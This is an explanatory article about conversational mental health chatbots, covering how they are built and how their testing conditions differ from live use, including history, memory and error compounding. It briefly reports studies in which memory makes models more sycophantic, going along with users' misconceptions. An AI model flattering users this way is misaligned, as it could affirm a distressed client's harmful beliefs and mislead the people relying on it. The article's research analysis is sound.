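# Conversational mental health AI in testing and in live use

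## What are conversational mental health systems, and what is a configuration?

Conversational mental health systems are programs that exchange messages with people who want emotional support, help with symptoms such as low mood or worry, or advice about a mental health problem. Research papers call these people users, seekers or patients; the counselling term "client" covers all of them. The programs go back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA picked a keyword out of the client's sentence and turned it into a question. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who mentions trouble with "my mother" and gets the reply "tell me more about your mother". Weizenbaum was surprised that people found the program comforting even though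 it understood nothing.

There are currently three kinds of system: scripted chatbots, purpose-built systems that run on a language model, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT that people also use for support. Developers and researchers test all three, often under conditions that differ from those in which clients later use them. How much this difference matters depends a good deal on the kind of system.

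### Scripted chatbots and the "virtual mental health assistant"

The best-known scripted chatbot is Woebot, which dates from 2017. According to Woebot Health, staff writers composed everything Woebot says and clinicians reviewed it. The conversation follows a large decision tree, in which the client's answer determines the next piece of text. The content came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, which reports a two-week trial with college students, found a significant fall in depression among those who used Woebot. To the authors' knowledge, it was the first randomised trial of a text-based conversational program for therapy.

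A scripted chatbot may still use a language model. In a statement of its AI principles, Woebot Health describes using one to sort the client's message into a category, and the software then shows the text that a human wrote for that category. A chatbot is scripted if a person wrote the words the client reads, however the software selects them.

Researchers in this period often used the term "virtual mental health assistants". *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) defines these as AI-based agents that offer emotional support through structured conversation, screen people for mental health conditions, and alert professionals to those who need their help. This is more ambitious than chatting because it involves a clinician. Sarkar and colleagues found that existing products mostly worked as simple information agents. They suggested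 meditation, relaxation exercises or positive affirmations, and did little to get a client from self-monitoring to an appointment. Of the eleven existing systems in the paper's table, only two, Limbic and Alleviate, are credited with any testing on its safety measure. The table is a poor guide to which product was better, because it relies on public user reviews and a survey of 40 people that covered three of the systems, but it does show how little safety testing had been documented by 2023.

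### Systems that write their own replies

Purpose-built systems replace the script with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers give the model clinical instructions, further training on suitable dialogues, or both. Examples include Therabot from Dartmouth College, Ash from Slingshot AI, Ebb from the meditation company Headspace, and Cady, a research chatbot that two German universities developed for young people with depression. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) describes the closure of the Woebot app in 2025 as a sign of the shift from scripts to language models, but also attributes it to regulatory uncertainty.

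The boundary with scripted chatbots is not always clear. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, place Wysa and Youper in a separate hybrid category because both combine fixed rules with more flexible language processing. Labels in the literature can also be unreliable. Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Mirror*, sensibly advise against vague terms such as "AI therapist", which can lead people to trust a program too much, but they also list Woebot among the first generative therapy systems, which contradicts Woebot Health's own description of the product.

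General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built to answer questions on any subject, and clients also bring their troubles to them. Some cases fall in between. Golden and Aboujaoude mention a persona on the platform Character.ai called "Licensed CBT Therapist", which has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Sixteen per cent had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, as had 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Much of this use is looking things up. Only 9% of adults said they had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion. Similarly, 10% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) said they ever use chatbots for emotional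 support or advice.

Some reported figures are much higher, but they usually describe a narrower group. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a survey in which 48.7% of respondents had used such tools for mental health, but all 499 respondents said they had a mental health condition, and they were not randomly sampled. Among patients at a German psychotherapy outpatient clinic, Diel and colleagues found that 245 of 812 (30.1%) had at some point consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 who answered a further question, 121 had consulted one during what they considered a personal crisis. Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. According to Golden and Aboujaoude, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which was 1.2 million people when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

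### What a language model does with a conversation

A language model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Cady runs at 1. Two clients who type the same sentence can therefore get different replies, and so can one client who types it twice.

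The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between replies. A turn is one client message and the system's reply to it. At each new turn, the product reassembles the model's input text. This text includes the history, which is the earlier messages from both sides, so the system's reply in turn three is part of the input for turn four. If a product has memory, it also adds notes or excerpts from previous conversations.

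The system prompt comes before all this. It is a set of instructions from the developer that the client normally never sees. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), for example, describe Cady's prompt in detail in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*. They built it in layers. The top layer stays constant and gives the chatbot's identity, its conversational style and what to do in an emergency. A middle layer names the treatment module. The lowest layer changes as the session moves through its seven phases, from a first check on mood to a review of the client's plan, and a checking mechanism keeps the chatbot in each phase until that phase is finished.

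Instructions can fail, so many products add other safeguards. One is a safety classifier, a separate model that scans messages for signs of risk and triggers a fixed response or an alert. In Woebot Health's experimental version of Woebot with generated replies, a classifier first checked everything the client typed. If it detected an intention to harm oneself or someone else, the software offered the client a list of helplines instead of sending the message to the language model.

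Testing adds one more component, a scorer for the replies. Scoring by clinicians is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge. This is a large language model (LLM) that scores another model's replies against written criteria, such as whether the reply asked about suicidal thoughts when the client hinted at them. An LLM judge can score thousands of conversations overnight, but each study has to establish whether the judge's scores agree with those of clinicians.

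### Reviewing a script and reviewing generated text

With a scripted chatbot, clients receive nearly the same thing that reviewers see. Kuhlmeier and colleagues point out that professionals can read all the prewritten messages and follow all the paths in a single review before release. Clinicians therefore have a chance to remove any sentence before a client sees it. For programs with a clinical purpose, Woebot Health also had its lines rated for treatment fidelity, which is how closely a treatment keeps to the established method. A script can still be clumsy, and the software can pick the wrong branch.

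A generative system has no finite list of sentences to read, so a reviewer can only look at samples, and good samples are hard to get. Kuhlmeier and colleagues studied how well Cady conducts a first session of behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which the client plans enjoyable or meaningful activities. They had a language model play the clients, because depressed people might receive something harmful and often lack the energy for long studies. They started from five case descriptions and varied severity, age, willingness to open up and several other traits to create 2,112 different simulated clients. Their ten psychotherapists had time for 48 dialogues, which covered about 2% of the simulated clients, with one conversation each, in the first session of one of Cady's five modules.

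An experiment at Woebot Health allows a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of review. In 2023 Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, gave 160 adults either the scripted Woebot or a version with generated replies for two weeks. Before launch, testers playing 42 invented personas had found no breach of the generative version's rules, which included bans on diagnosis and medical advice. During the trial, software checked each generated reply for its format and for banned words. No one read the replies until the trial was over, when reviewers read all 2,207. They found no broken rules but marked four replies as undesired. Three were in Spanish, to a client who had written in Spanish. The fourth told a client who had said only that they felt hungover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". No rule forbade that remark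 and it hadn't come up in testing with the 42 personas, but a clinician reviewing a script would have cut it.

Four odd replies in 2,207 is a good result, but the conditions were easy. The trial excluded people with a recent suicide attempt or a suicidal plan, and the model filled in parts of a structured exercise rather than conversing freely. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for the company. The 100% success rate on the rules that Campellone and colleagues report is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if the true rate were one violation in every 740 replies, a sample of this size would contain no violations about one time in twenty. That calculation treats the replies as independent, which overstates how much the sample shows, because they went to only 81 people. At one violation in every 740 replies, a service that sends a million replies would commit more than a thousand violations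 each day.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies, so everyday conversations about stress and relationships are less well examined. Testers may not catch later what they miss before release. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks for evaluating these tools, including their own, and found that none sets out a systematic way to monitor for harm after launch.

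### Deployment and evaluation configurations

The same language model can behave quite differently in two products, or in a product and a test, because so much else differs. The deployment configuration is everything that determines what a live client receives. The evaluation configuration covers the same things during a test, including who or what plays the client.

| Part | Deployment configuration | Evaluation configuration |
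|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whatever the service runs that day; the provider may update it | Usually one fixed version |
| Instructions | The product's full system prompt | The same prompt, a shortened one, or none |
| Source of earlier replies | The system itself | The system itself, a human counsellor, or another model |
| Client | A person seeking support | A tester, a fixed list of messages, a recorded client, or a language model |
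| Memory | Notes from past conversations, if the product keeps them | Often empty |
| Safety layers | Classifiers, filters, helpline messages | All, some or none of these |
| Interface | An app or website, with its own notices and limits | Often a direct connection to the model |
| Human oversight | Clinicians or other staff in some services, nobody in others | Raters who read the transcripts afterwards, or an LLM judge |

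The two tests described above differ in how closely they resemble live use. Woebot Health's testers used the same features that trial participants would later use, including the filters, and the main difference was that the testers took the place of clients. Kuhlmeier and colleagues kept Cady's full prompt and let it build on its own earlier replies, but they replaced the client with a language model and stopped after one session, so no reply could depend on what a client had said the week before. A test is much further from live use when a researcher sends a general-purpose model one alarming question through a direct connection and grades the answer. Such a test leaves out, among other things, the notifications that ChatGPT's parental controls send to parents when a teenager may be at risk. OpenAI's *update on mental health related work* describes these notifications and a planned feature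 for alerting an adult's chosen contact.

These differences can bias test results in either direction. If a test omits the safety classifier, the system may look more dangerous than the product is. A short conversation with a cooperative stand-in for the user can make it look safer, because harmful replies may come after dozens of turns or in response to a message no tester thought to try.

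## How does a live system use its own earlier replies?

A language model retains nothing between replies, so the product's software rebuilds the model's input every time the client sends a message. The input starts with the system prompt, followed by any stored notes about the client, the earlier messages from both sides in order, and the new message. After the model replies, the software adds the reply to its record of the conversation and includes it in the next input.

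By default, the product keeps the conversation history, including the model's earlier replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request and adds each reply to it before the next request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives much the same instructions. Both companies can also keep the history on their own servers, though Anthropic's version expires five minutes after the last request. This saves the developer some work but doesn't give the model a memory of its own. OpenAI still bills the developer for all the earlier messages as input at every turn, because they go through the model again.

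Each message in the list is labelled as coming from the developer, the client or the model, but nobody checks the label. Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier messages themselves, and OpenAI's technical reference describes messages with the model's label as "presumed" to come from the model. In live use, the model has normally written these messages itself, so it continues from its own history. A test can instead supply a reference history, in which a human counsellor or another model wrote the replies.

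### A misreading over three turns

Suppose an exhausted client writes to a support chatbot, "I've stopped going to choir. I get home from work and just can't face it." The model replies that being around people can feel overwhelming, and asks what worries the client about seeing the other singers. This misreading is small and plausible, since nothing in the message rules it out. The client hadn't thought of it that way but answers, "I suppose they'd ask where I've been." The model now describes a fear of being judged and suggests going for the first half hour. The client's third message is "Maybe. I'm awake half the night at the moment, so I don't know."

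| Turn | Messages the model receives, in order | What it replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt; client on missing choir | Asks what is worrying about the other singers |
| 2 | System prompt; client on missing choir; question about the other singers; client on being asked where they've been | Describes a fear of being judged, suggests half an hour |
| 3 | System prompt; client on missing choir; question about the other singers; client on being asked where they've been; fear of being judged and half an hour; client on lying awake | Probably treats the bad nights as worry about people |

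By the third turn, the model's input includes its own replies, which state the misreading outright, and the client's second message, which seems to confirm it. The client only mentioned the other singers because the model had asked about them. Given this text, the model is likely to explain the sleeplessness as social worry. A clinician who saw only the client's first and third messages would notice that the client has dropped an activity, is worn out after work and isn't sleeping, and would ask about depression.

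Deleting the model's replies from the history would not fully solve this problem, because the history would still contain the client's remark about being asked where they've been. The client's reaction can also correct a mistake. If the client had written "It's not the people, I'm just shattered", that correction would have stayed in the history too.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of a model's own earlier replies in tasks such as coding, maths and database queries. They took finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small gain. Next they took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when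 it received the whole task at once, and blanked out one reply at a time. Most individual replies made no difference, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result. That share is high partly because Li and colleagues had picked conversations that went badly and had about six replies to try in each.

The experiment kept the user's messages fixed, so it did not measure how replies affect the user. In counselling, that effect may well be larger than the one it measured, because a client's account of their own trouble can change with the questions they are asked. A misleading reply doesn't change which database query a user wants.

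Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, use the term "context pollution" for mistakes and habits of style that spread from one reply to the next. In one example, a user asks for code and later asks the model to switch to a different method. The model carries over a setting from the old method, but gets the code right when its earlier reply is left out of the input. In real conversations about maths, coding, writing and similar subjects, they found that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, or better. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. Counselling probably has fewer such messages, because remarks like "a bit better than last time" depend on what was said before.

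### When the history gets long

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers, gives GPT-5's input limit as 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. Few support conversations come near that length. Developers may still want to shorten the history much earlier, because long inputs cost more, slow replies and can distract the model from the latest message. The guide compares two methods of doing this, trimming and summarising, using customer service as its example.

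Trimming keeps the most recent turns and drops the rest. The guide's sample code keeps eight turns unless the developer chooses another number. With that setting, if a client mentions suicidal thoughts in turn 2 and nobody refers to them again, the input no longer includes them by turn 10. The client can still scroll up to the message and may reasonably assume that the system is taking it into account. A safety plan or a change of medication can be dropped in the same way.

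Trimming can also remove a misreading, but not reliably. If the choir client's product kept only two turns, the model at turn 3 would no longer receive its own first reply or the client's first message, which contained the sentence that pointed to exhaustion. It would still receive the client's remark about the other singers and its own reply about being judged, which misinterpreted that sentence.

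When a product summarises a conversation, a language model condenses the older turns into a short text. OpenAI's sample code puts this text back into the history labelled as one of the model's own replies. A good summary can preserve the suicidal thoughts from turn 2, the medication and the safety plan in a few lines. But summaries can also drop details or give them the wrong weight, and OpenAI warns that a wrong fact in a summary can "poison future behavior". For the choir client, the summary might read "avoids choir because of fear of judgement", with none of the original wording left to check it against. In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the summarising model to mark uncertain facts as unverified, but this helps only if the model identifies its earlier guess as uncertain.

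What a summary keeps depends largely on what the developer asks it to contain. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which deals with summaries that drop side constraints, reproduces several summarising prompts. One calls for "the state, next steps, learnings", and another is for coding assistants. Such prompts suit work on a task, but in a support conversation the summary could easily leave out the client's request that the system stop suggesting they ring their sister. It could also paraphrase an answer that a clinician would want word for word. For example, a client who replied "not really" to a question about suicidal thoughts may be recorded as having denied them.

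### Memory between sessions

A new conversation starts with an empty history unless the product carries something over. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources, and notes that memory does not retain every detail. *PersistBench*, a 2026 test of when models should disregard stored memories, cites leaked system prompts as evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. It also notes that memories unrelated to the current subject can make replies worse or even harmful.

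Notes also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes during a chat, mostly when the user asked it to, and these notes became stale and eventually wrong. The current system revises its notes in the background, for example changing "a trip planned for July" to "a trip that took place in July". A stale note about a client might be that they live with a partner who has since moved out.

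Memory can also make a model too agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversation from 38 people and found that memory profiles produced the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with giving the model the old conversations. The memory systems made models more likely to go along with a user's misconception, and the step that extracts memories from the chat contributed substantially to this effect. Neither is a counselling study, but a more agreeable system could harm a client who is convinced that they are worthless by affirming that belief.

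How well a product can continue treatment also depends on what it records. *MACBT* (2026) describes a system for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that keeps a structured record of the client's distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking such as expecting the worst. A generic summary of past sessions raised the system's continuity score from 0.87 to 1.48, but the structured record scored far higher. The generic summary lost the details about distortions that a CBT therapist uses to plan treatment.

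Even with well-organised notes, a system may not use them as a counsellor would. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built an assistant whose memory imitates that of commercial chatbots. Before each turn, the software assembled up to 6,144 tokens of notes, starting with a core profile of the client, followed by summaries of past sessions and then notes by topic. The clients were language models based on chat histories donated by 22 people. Halfway through 60 sessions, each simulated client had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety.

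After the crisis, 7.4% of the replies that gave advice were premature, pushing longer-term steps on someone who wasn't ready for them, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations. The larger problem was that the assistant left out support that clinicians expected. In Min and colleagues' runs with suicidal thoughts, this happened in 59% of the scored sessions if the client never returned to the crisis, and in 31% if the client did. Most often, the assistant did not follow up or help plan next steps. These are simulations with a fairly small model as the assistant, so the exact rates may not carry over to a commercial product. Still, a counsellor who heard about suicidal thoughts last week would normally ask about them this week without waiting for the client to raise them.

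### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", a separate channel the company has built to carry this kind of information between conversations. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they see no point in going on, then open a new conversation on Thursday with a factual question about medicines. The question would look ordinary without the context from Monday.

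A safety summary is a short factual note, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about risk-related information from an earlier conversation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, though it doesn't say how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should draw on and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this information, for example by calming the situation or refusing to give dangerous details.

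OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. The single-conversation gains presumably came more from the new training than from the summaries, because the history already included the earlier messages.

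These gains are large, but it is hard to tell how safe ChatGPT now is because OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The test cases were also deliberately difficult, so neither figure would reflect everyday use.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying, because a false note can affect how ChatGPT treats a client in later conversations. OpenAI does not report how many summaries contained a serious error. It found that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, but that test doesn't cover the people a mistaken note would affect most, such as a novelist writing about suicide or someone who pasted in a message from a friend in crisis.

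Clients cannot opt out of this by changing their memory settings. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the system may use safety-relevant information from earlier conversations even in a temporary chat with personalisation turned off. A decent argument for this is that people at risk might otherwise switch off the protection. However, OpenAI's help pages describe how to correct or delete ordinary memories, but not safety summaries.

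### EmoTrace: storing the model's interpretation

Safety summaries are supposed to contain facts. In *EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the system also stores its interpretation of the client. The paper starts from the idea that a supporter forms a view of what someone is feeling, acts on it, and revises it after seeing how the person responds. An ordinary chatbot carries only the wording of its reply into the next turn, so the model has to work out again what that reply was meant to do.

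EmoTrace writes three labels before each reply: the client's emotional state, the support strategy, and the emotion to convey. It keeps these labels in the history with the reply for up to eight turns. For the choir client, it might store "fear" as the client's emotion and a question as the strategy. Training first teaches the model to favor labels that lead to better conversations over the following turns, and then to word its replies well for a given set of labels.

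Zhang and colleagues tested this in rollouts, conversations in which EmoTrace builds on its own replies while another language model plays the client. A judge scores each turn, and the scores are added into a return, b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + …, where each b is a turn's score as a fraction of the maximum and the discount γ gives later turns less weight. EmoTrace was level with its strongest rival after three turns and ahead after five and eight. Human raters who did not know which system was which compared 240 pairs of eight-turn conversations and preferred EmoTrace to every rival.

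The clearest evidence that storing the labels helps comes from a version of EmoTrace that writes them but does not keep them for the next turn. Its eight-turn return was 2.21, against 2.64 for the full system. Removing the training that looks ahead to later turns lowered the return more, to 1.98, so a developer who added stored labels to an existing chatbot without that training shouldn't expect the full gain. All the systems in this comparison used a model with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A larger model may be better at recovering the intent of its earlier replies from the text alone.

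A wrong label could mislead the model in the next turn. Zhang and colleagues checked how often one error followed another, counting a label as wrong if it differed from the one in the dataset. After a wrong emotion label, EmoTrace got the next one wrong 31% of the time, compared with 42% for a version without the two special training stages. After a wrong strategy label, the error rates were 54% and 68%. EmoTrace also recovered faster, in 1.4 turns instead of 2.3 for emotions and 1.8 instead of 2.9 for strategies. In one conversation, it labelled the client's emotion as sadness when the dataset had disgust, but its label matched the dataset again by the next reply.

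Zhang and colleagues credit the stored labels for this, but the two systems also differed in their training, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Errors still come in runs. EmoTrace mislabels emotions about 15% of the time overall, but roughly twice as often after a mistake. Some clients are harder to read than others, which would produce runs of errors even if the stored labels did no harm.

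EmoTrace stores a guess in the same form as a well-founded judgement. *PsyProbe* (2026) describes a counselling system that updates its running clinical notes more cautiously. It changes an entry only when the client's words give direct evidence for the change, and it marks inferences as such. Under that rule, the notes on the choir client would have recorded that the client had stopped going and couldn't face it after work, and would have marked the fear of other people as a guess.

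## Whose replies are in the history when a counselling model is tested?

When a counselling model is tested, the conversation history may contain the model's own earlier replies, as in live use, or replies from a reference conversation. This choice limits what the test can detect. Whether the client's next message depends on the tested model's reply also matters.

### Six test arrangements

The table lists the common arrangements, roughly from least to most like live use.

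| Arrangement | Who wrote the earlier replies | Does the client react to the tested model? |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | Nobody, as there is no history | No |
| Reference history | A counsellor or another model, in a dataset | No, the client's messages answer the dataset's replies |
| Replayed real conversation | The system the client was using at the time | No, the client reacted to that system |
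| Scripted client | The tested model | No, the messages are fixed in advance |
| Simulated client | The tested model | Yes, but a language model plays the client |
| Human tester | The tested model | Yes, but the tester is usually not seeking help |

Single-message tests came first, largely because of the available data. Early datasets of emotional support paired one forum post with one response, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues point out in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022). The first large multi-turn collection, ESConv, appeared in 2021, and its conversations average about 30 messages.

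With transcripts like these, a researcher can run a reference-history test by cutting a conversation just before one of the supporter's replies, having a model write that reply, and comparing it with the supporter's own. Cheng and colleagues used this test on MultiESC, a system that plans its support strategy several turns ahead. When they removed the part that looks ahead, BLEU-2, which measures word overlap with the human replies, fell only from 9.18 to 9.15. The planning may not have helped much, but MultiESC also had no chance to carry out a plan, because the history at every turn contained the human supporter's replies instead of its own.

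In a replayed real conversation, the client was really seeking help, but the earlier replies come from whatever system that client was using. With a scripted client, the history contains the tested model's own replies, but the client's lines can't respond to them. If the model asks how long the client has been sleeping badly, the next line of the script may be about an argument at work. It is debatable which of the two is closer to live use.

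*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) uses simulated clients to compare emotional support systems. A language model plays a client with a current problem, a life history, a personality and a level of trust in the process. The same simulated client talks separately to two systems, for up to 20 turns each. Pairs of language models tend to get stuck thanking each other and saying goodbye, so a small classifier ends the conversation when that starts. Madani and Srihari object to scoring replies against a single transcript because this assumes there is one correct reply, whereas counsellors can respond well in several ways.

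Human testers come closest to live use, but they are expensive. In *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation*, Cui, Meng and colleagues (2022) had annotators hold 50 ten-turn conversations with each chatbot. For large-scale testing, the researchers considered this method too expensive and subjective, so they had each chatbot talk to itself instead.

### CPsyCoun's method and its live equivalent

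Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CPsyCoun*, give a precise definition of a reference-history test for Chinese-language counselling models. Take a dialogue of m turns from a dataset, where qᵢ is the client's message in turn i and rᵢ is the counsellor's reply. The method splits the dialogue into m separate tasks. In task i, the tested model f receives the client's message and everything before it, and writes its own reply r̂ᵢ:

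r̂ᵢ = f(hᵢ, qᵢ), where hᵢ = (q₁, r₁), …, (qᵢ₋₁, rᵢ₋₁)

In the first task there is no history, so the model receives only q₁. GPT-4 then gives each reply a score ŝᵢ, and the score for the dialogue is the average:

s = (ŝ₁ + ŝ₂ + … + ŝₘ) / m

The history hᵢ contains r, the dataset's replies, and never r̂, the tested model's. In live use, the equation becomes

r̂ᵢ = f(ĥᵢ, q̂ᵢ), where ĥᵢ = (q₁, r̂₁), (q̂₂, r̂₂), …, (q̂ᵢ₋₁, r̂ᵢ₋₁)

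Here q̂ᵢ is what the client writes after reading the model's previous reply. By turn 3, the two inputs have little in common:

- **Reference history:** q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃
- **Live use:** q₁, r̂₁, q̂₂, r̂₂, q̂₃

Only the client's opening message is certain to be the same. With a scripted client, the input would be q₁, r̂₁, q₂, r̂₂, q₃. This includes the model's own replies (r̂₁ and r̂₂), but the client's later messages (q₂ and q₃) are not reactions to them.

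The test set consists of 45 dialogues from a collection called SmileChat, five on each of nine topics. Dialogues in that collection average about six turns, so the test is unlikely to detect problems that take longer to develop. SmileChat's creators had ChatGPT expand single exchanges into full conversations, so the counsellor's replies in the reference history are another model's work, not a person's.

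Scoring replies separately hides some faults. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GLM-4, one of the tested models, tended to summarise the conversation in each reply, which earned it the highest score for comprehensiveness. In a live conversation, the client would have to read a recap every time, and the recaps would accumulate in the history. The test never puts two of GLM-4's replies into the same conversation, so it can't penalise the repetition itself, though GLM-4 did lose some marks for sounding less natural. Averaging also limits the effect of one dangerous reply among six good ones on the score.

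### A client who answers somebody else

Under reference history, the client's next message answers a reply that the tested model never gave. For example, the model mistakenly asked the exhausted choir client about the other singers. Suppose the dataset's counsellor had instead asked what the evenings were like, and the client had answered, "I lie on the sofa until midnight and then I can't sleep."

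In the first task of a reference-history test, the model loses marks for asking about the singers. In the second task, the history replaces that question with the counsellor's better one and includes the client's answer, which points fairly clearly to exhaustion and possibly depression. The model may well write a good reply, and the test gives it full credit. In live use, the client would have talked about the singers, and the model would not have learned about the evenings on the sofa.

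Replacing a model's earlier replies with the counsellor's can also lower the model's score. If the counsellor in the dataset missed something, a model that would have responded better still has to continue from the counsellor's replies. If it then raises what was missed, it may get a low score for changing the subject, particularly if the judge compares its reply with the counsellor's.

### How a 2% error rate can become 6.7%

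An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that in a 20-turn conversation, a model errs on 2% of turns while its history contains no errors, and on 30% of turns after its first error.

A reference-history test with an error-free dataset reports an error rate of 2%, because it restores a clean history before every turn. In live use, the model reaches turn t without an earlier error with probability 0.98ᵗ⁻¹. Its chance of an error at turn t is therefore

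0.02 × 0.98ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.30 × (1 − 0.98ᵗ⁻¹) = 0.30 − 0.28 × 0.98ᵗ⁻¹

| Turn | Chance that there has been no earlier error | Chance of an error at this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 68.1% | 10.9% |

Adding up all 20 turns gives the expected number of errors in a conversation:

20 × 0.30 − 0.28 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 6 − 4.65 = 1.35

Dividing by 20 gives about 6.7% per turn, more than three times the 2% rate in the test. At the test rate, the chance of at least one error in the 20-turn conversation is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

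That 33% does not depend on what happens after the first error, so anyone could calculate it from the test result. The test does not measure how many more errors follow the first. Conversations with at least one error would average 1.2 errors if the risk stayed at 2% per turn, but they average about four when it rises to 30% after the first error.

The calculation assumes that all turns are equally difficult and that the 30% rate is the same after one error as after five. It also assumes that the client neither corrects the model nor gets drawn into its mistake, and that the model never fully recovers. The last assumption matters most, because if a single correct reply brought the model back to 2%, the live error rate would be only 2.7%. Counselling models probably fall between these two cases. EmoTrace's emotion labels, for example, recovered after a mistake, but not always at once.

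Testing with reference histories can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model makes errors on 3% of turns when the history is clean, but on only 5% once the history contains an error. It looks worse than the first model in the test, with an error rate of 3% against 2%. In live use, under the same assumptions, its error rate is about 3.5%, roughly half the first model's 6.7%. However, it makes at least one error in 46% of conversations, compared with 33% for the first model. If the error is giving out dangerous information, even one is unacceptable, so the first model is safer. If the error is misunderstanding what troubles the client, the second model is probably better because it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

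### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Experiments outside mental health have tested this idea directly. Researchers call the underlying problem exposure bias. In training, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, so it gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. The concept of exposure bias comes from work on tasks such as translation and image captioning, where the mistakes are single words. Cui and colleagues applied it to whole replies in a conversation.

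In one study, researchers trained BART, a language model, on casual conversations and used a classifier to check whether each reply fitted what had come before. By turn 10, 93.3% of replies were coherent when the history came from the dataset, but only 21.9% were coherent when the model continued from its own replies. The model played both sides of these conversations, and a human partner would probably have made the decline less steep by correcting it.

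Much of this did not show up in perplexity, the standard score, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on reference histories. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the human's actual reply, and lower is better. BART scored 17.8, well ahead of a single-turn version at 21.3. Yet when each model talked to itself for ten turns, the single-turn version was coherent more often, at 59.3% against 54.2%. When Cui and colleagues mixed some of BART's own replies into the training conversations, its coherence rose to about 68% and its perplexity barely changed.

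*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested more capable models with fixed user messages. It tested each model with its own replies in the history, and again with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. In tasks that depended on remembering an instruction from the start of the conversation, the open model Mixtral scored 3.21 out of 10 with its own replies and 7.11 with the checked ones. GPT-4 rose only from 9.71 to 9.89. In tasks where each turn stood largely on its own, none of the five models gained as much as 0.2 points.

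They also read 200 replies that had scored far worse in conversation than on their own. In 48% of these, mistakes from earlier turns had misled the model. These were some of the worst cases, so the share among ordinary replies would be lower.

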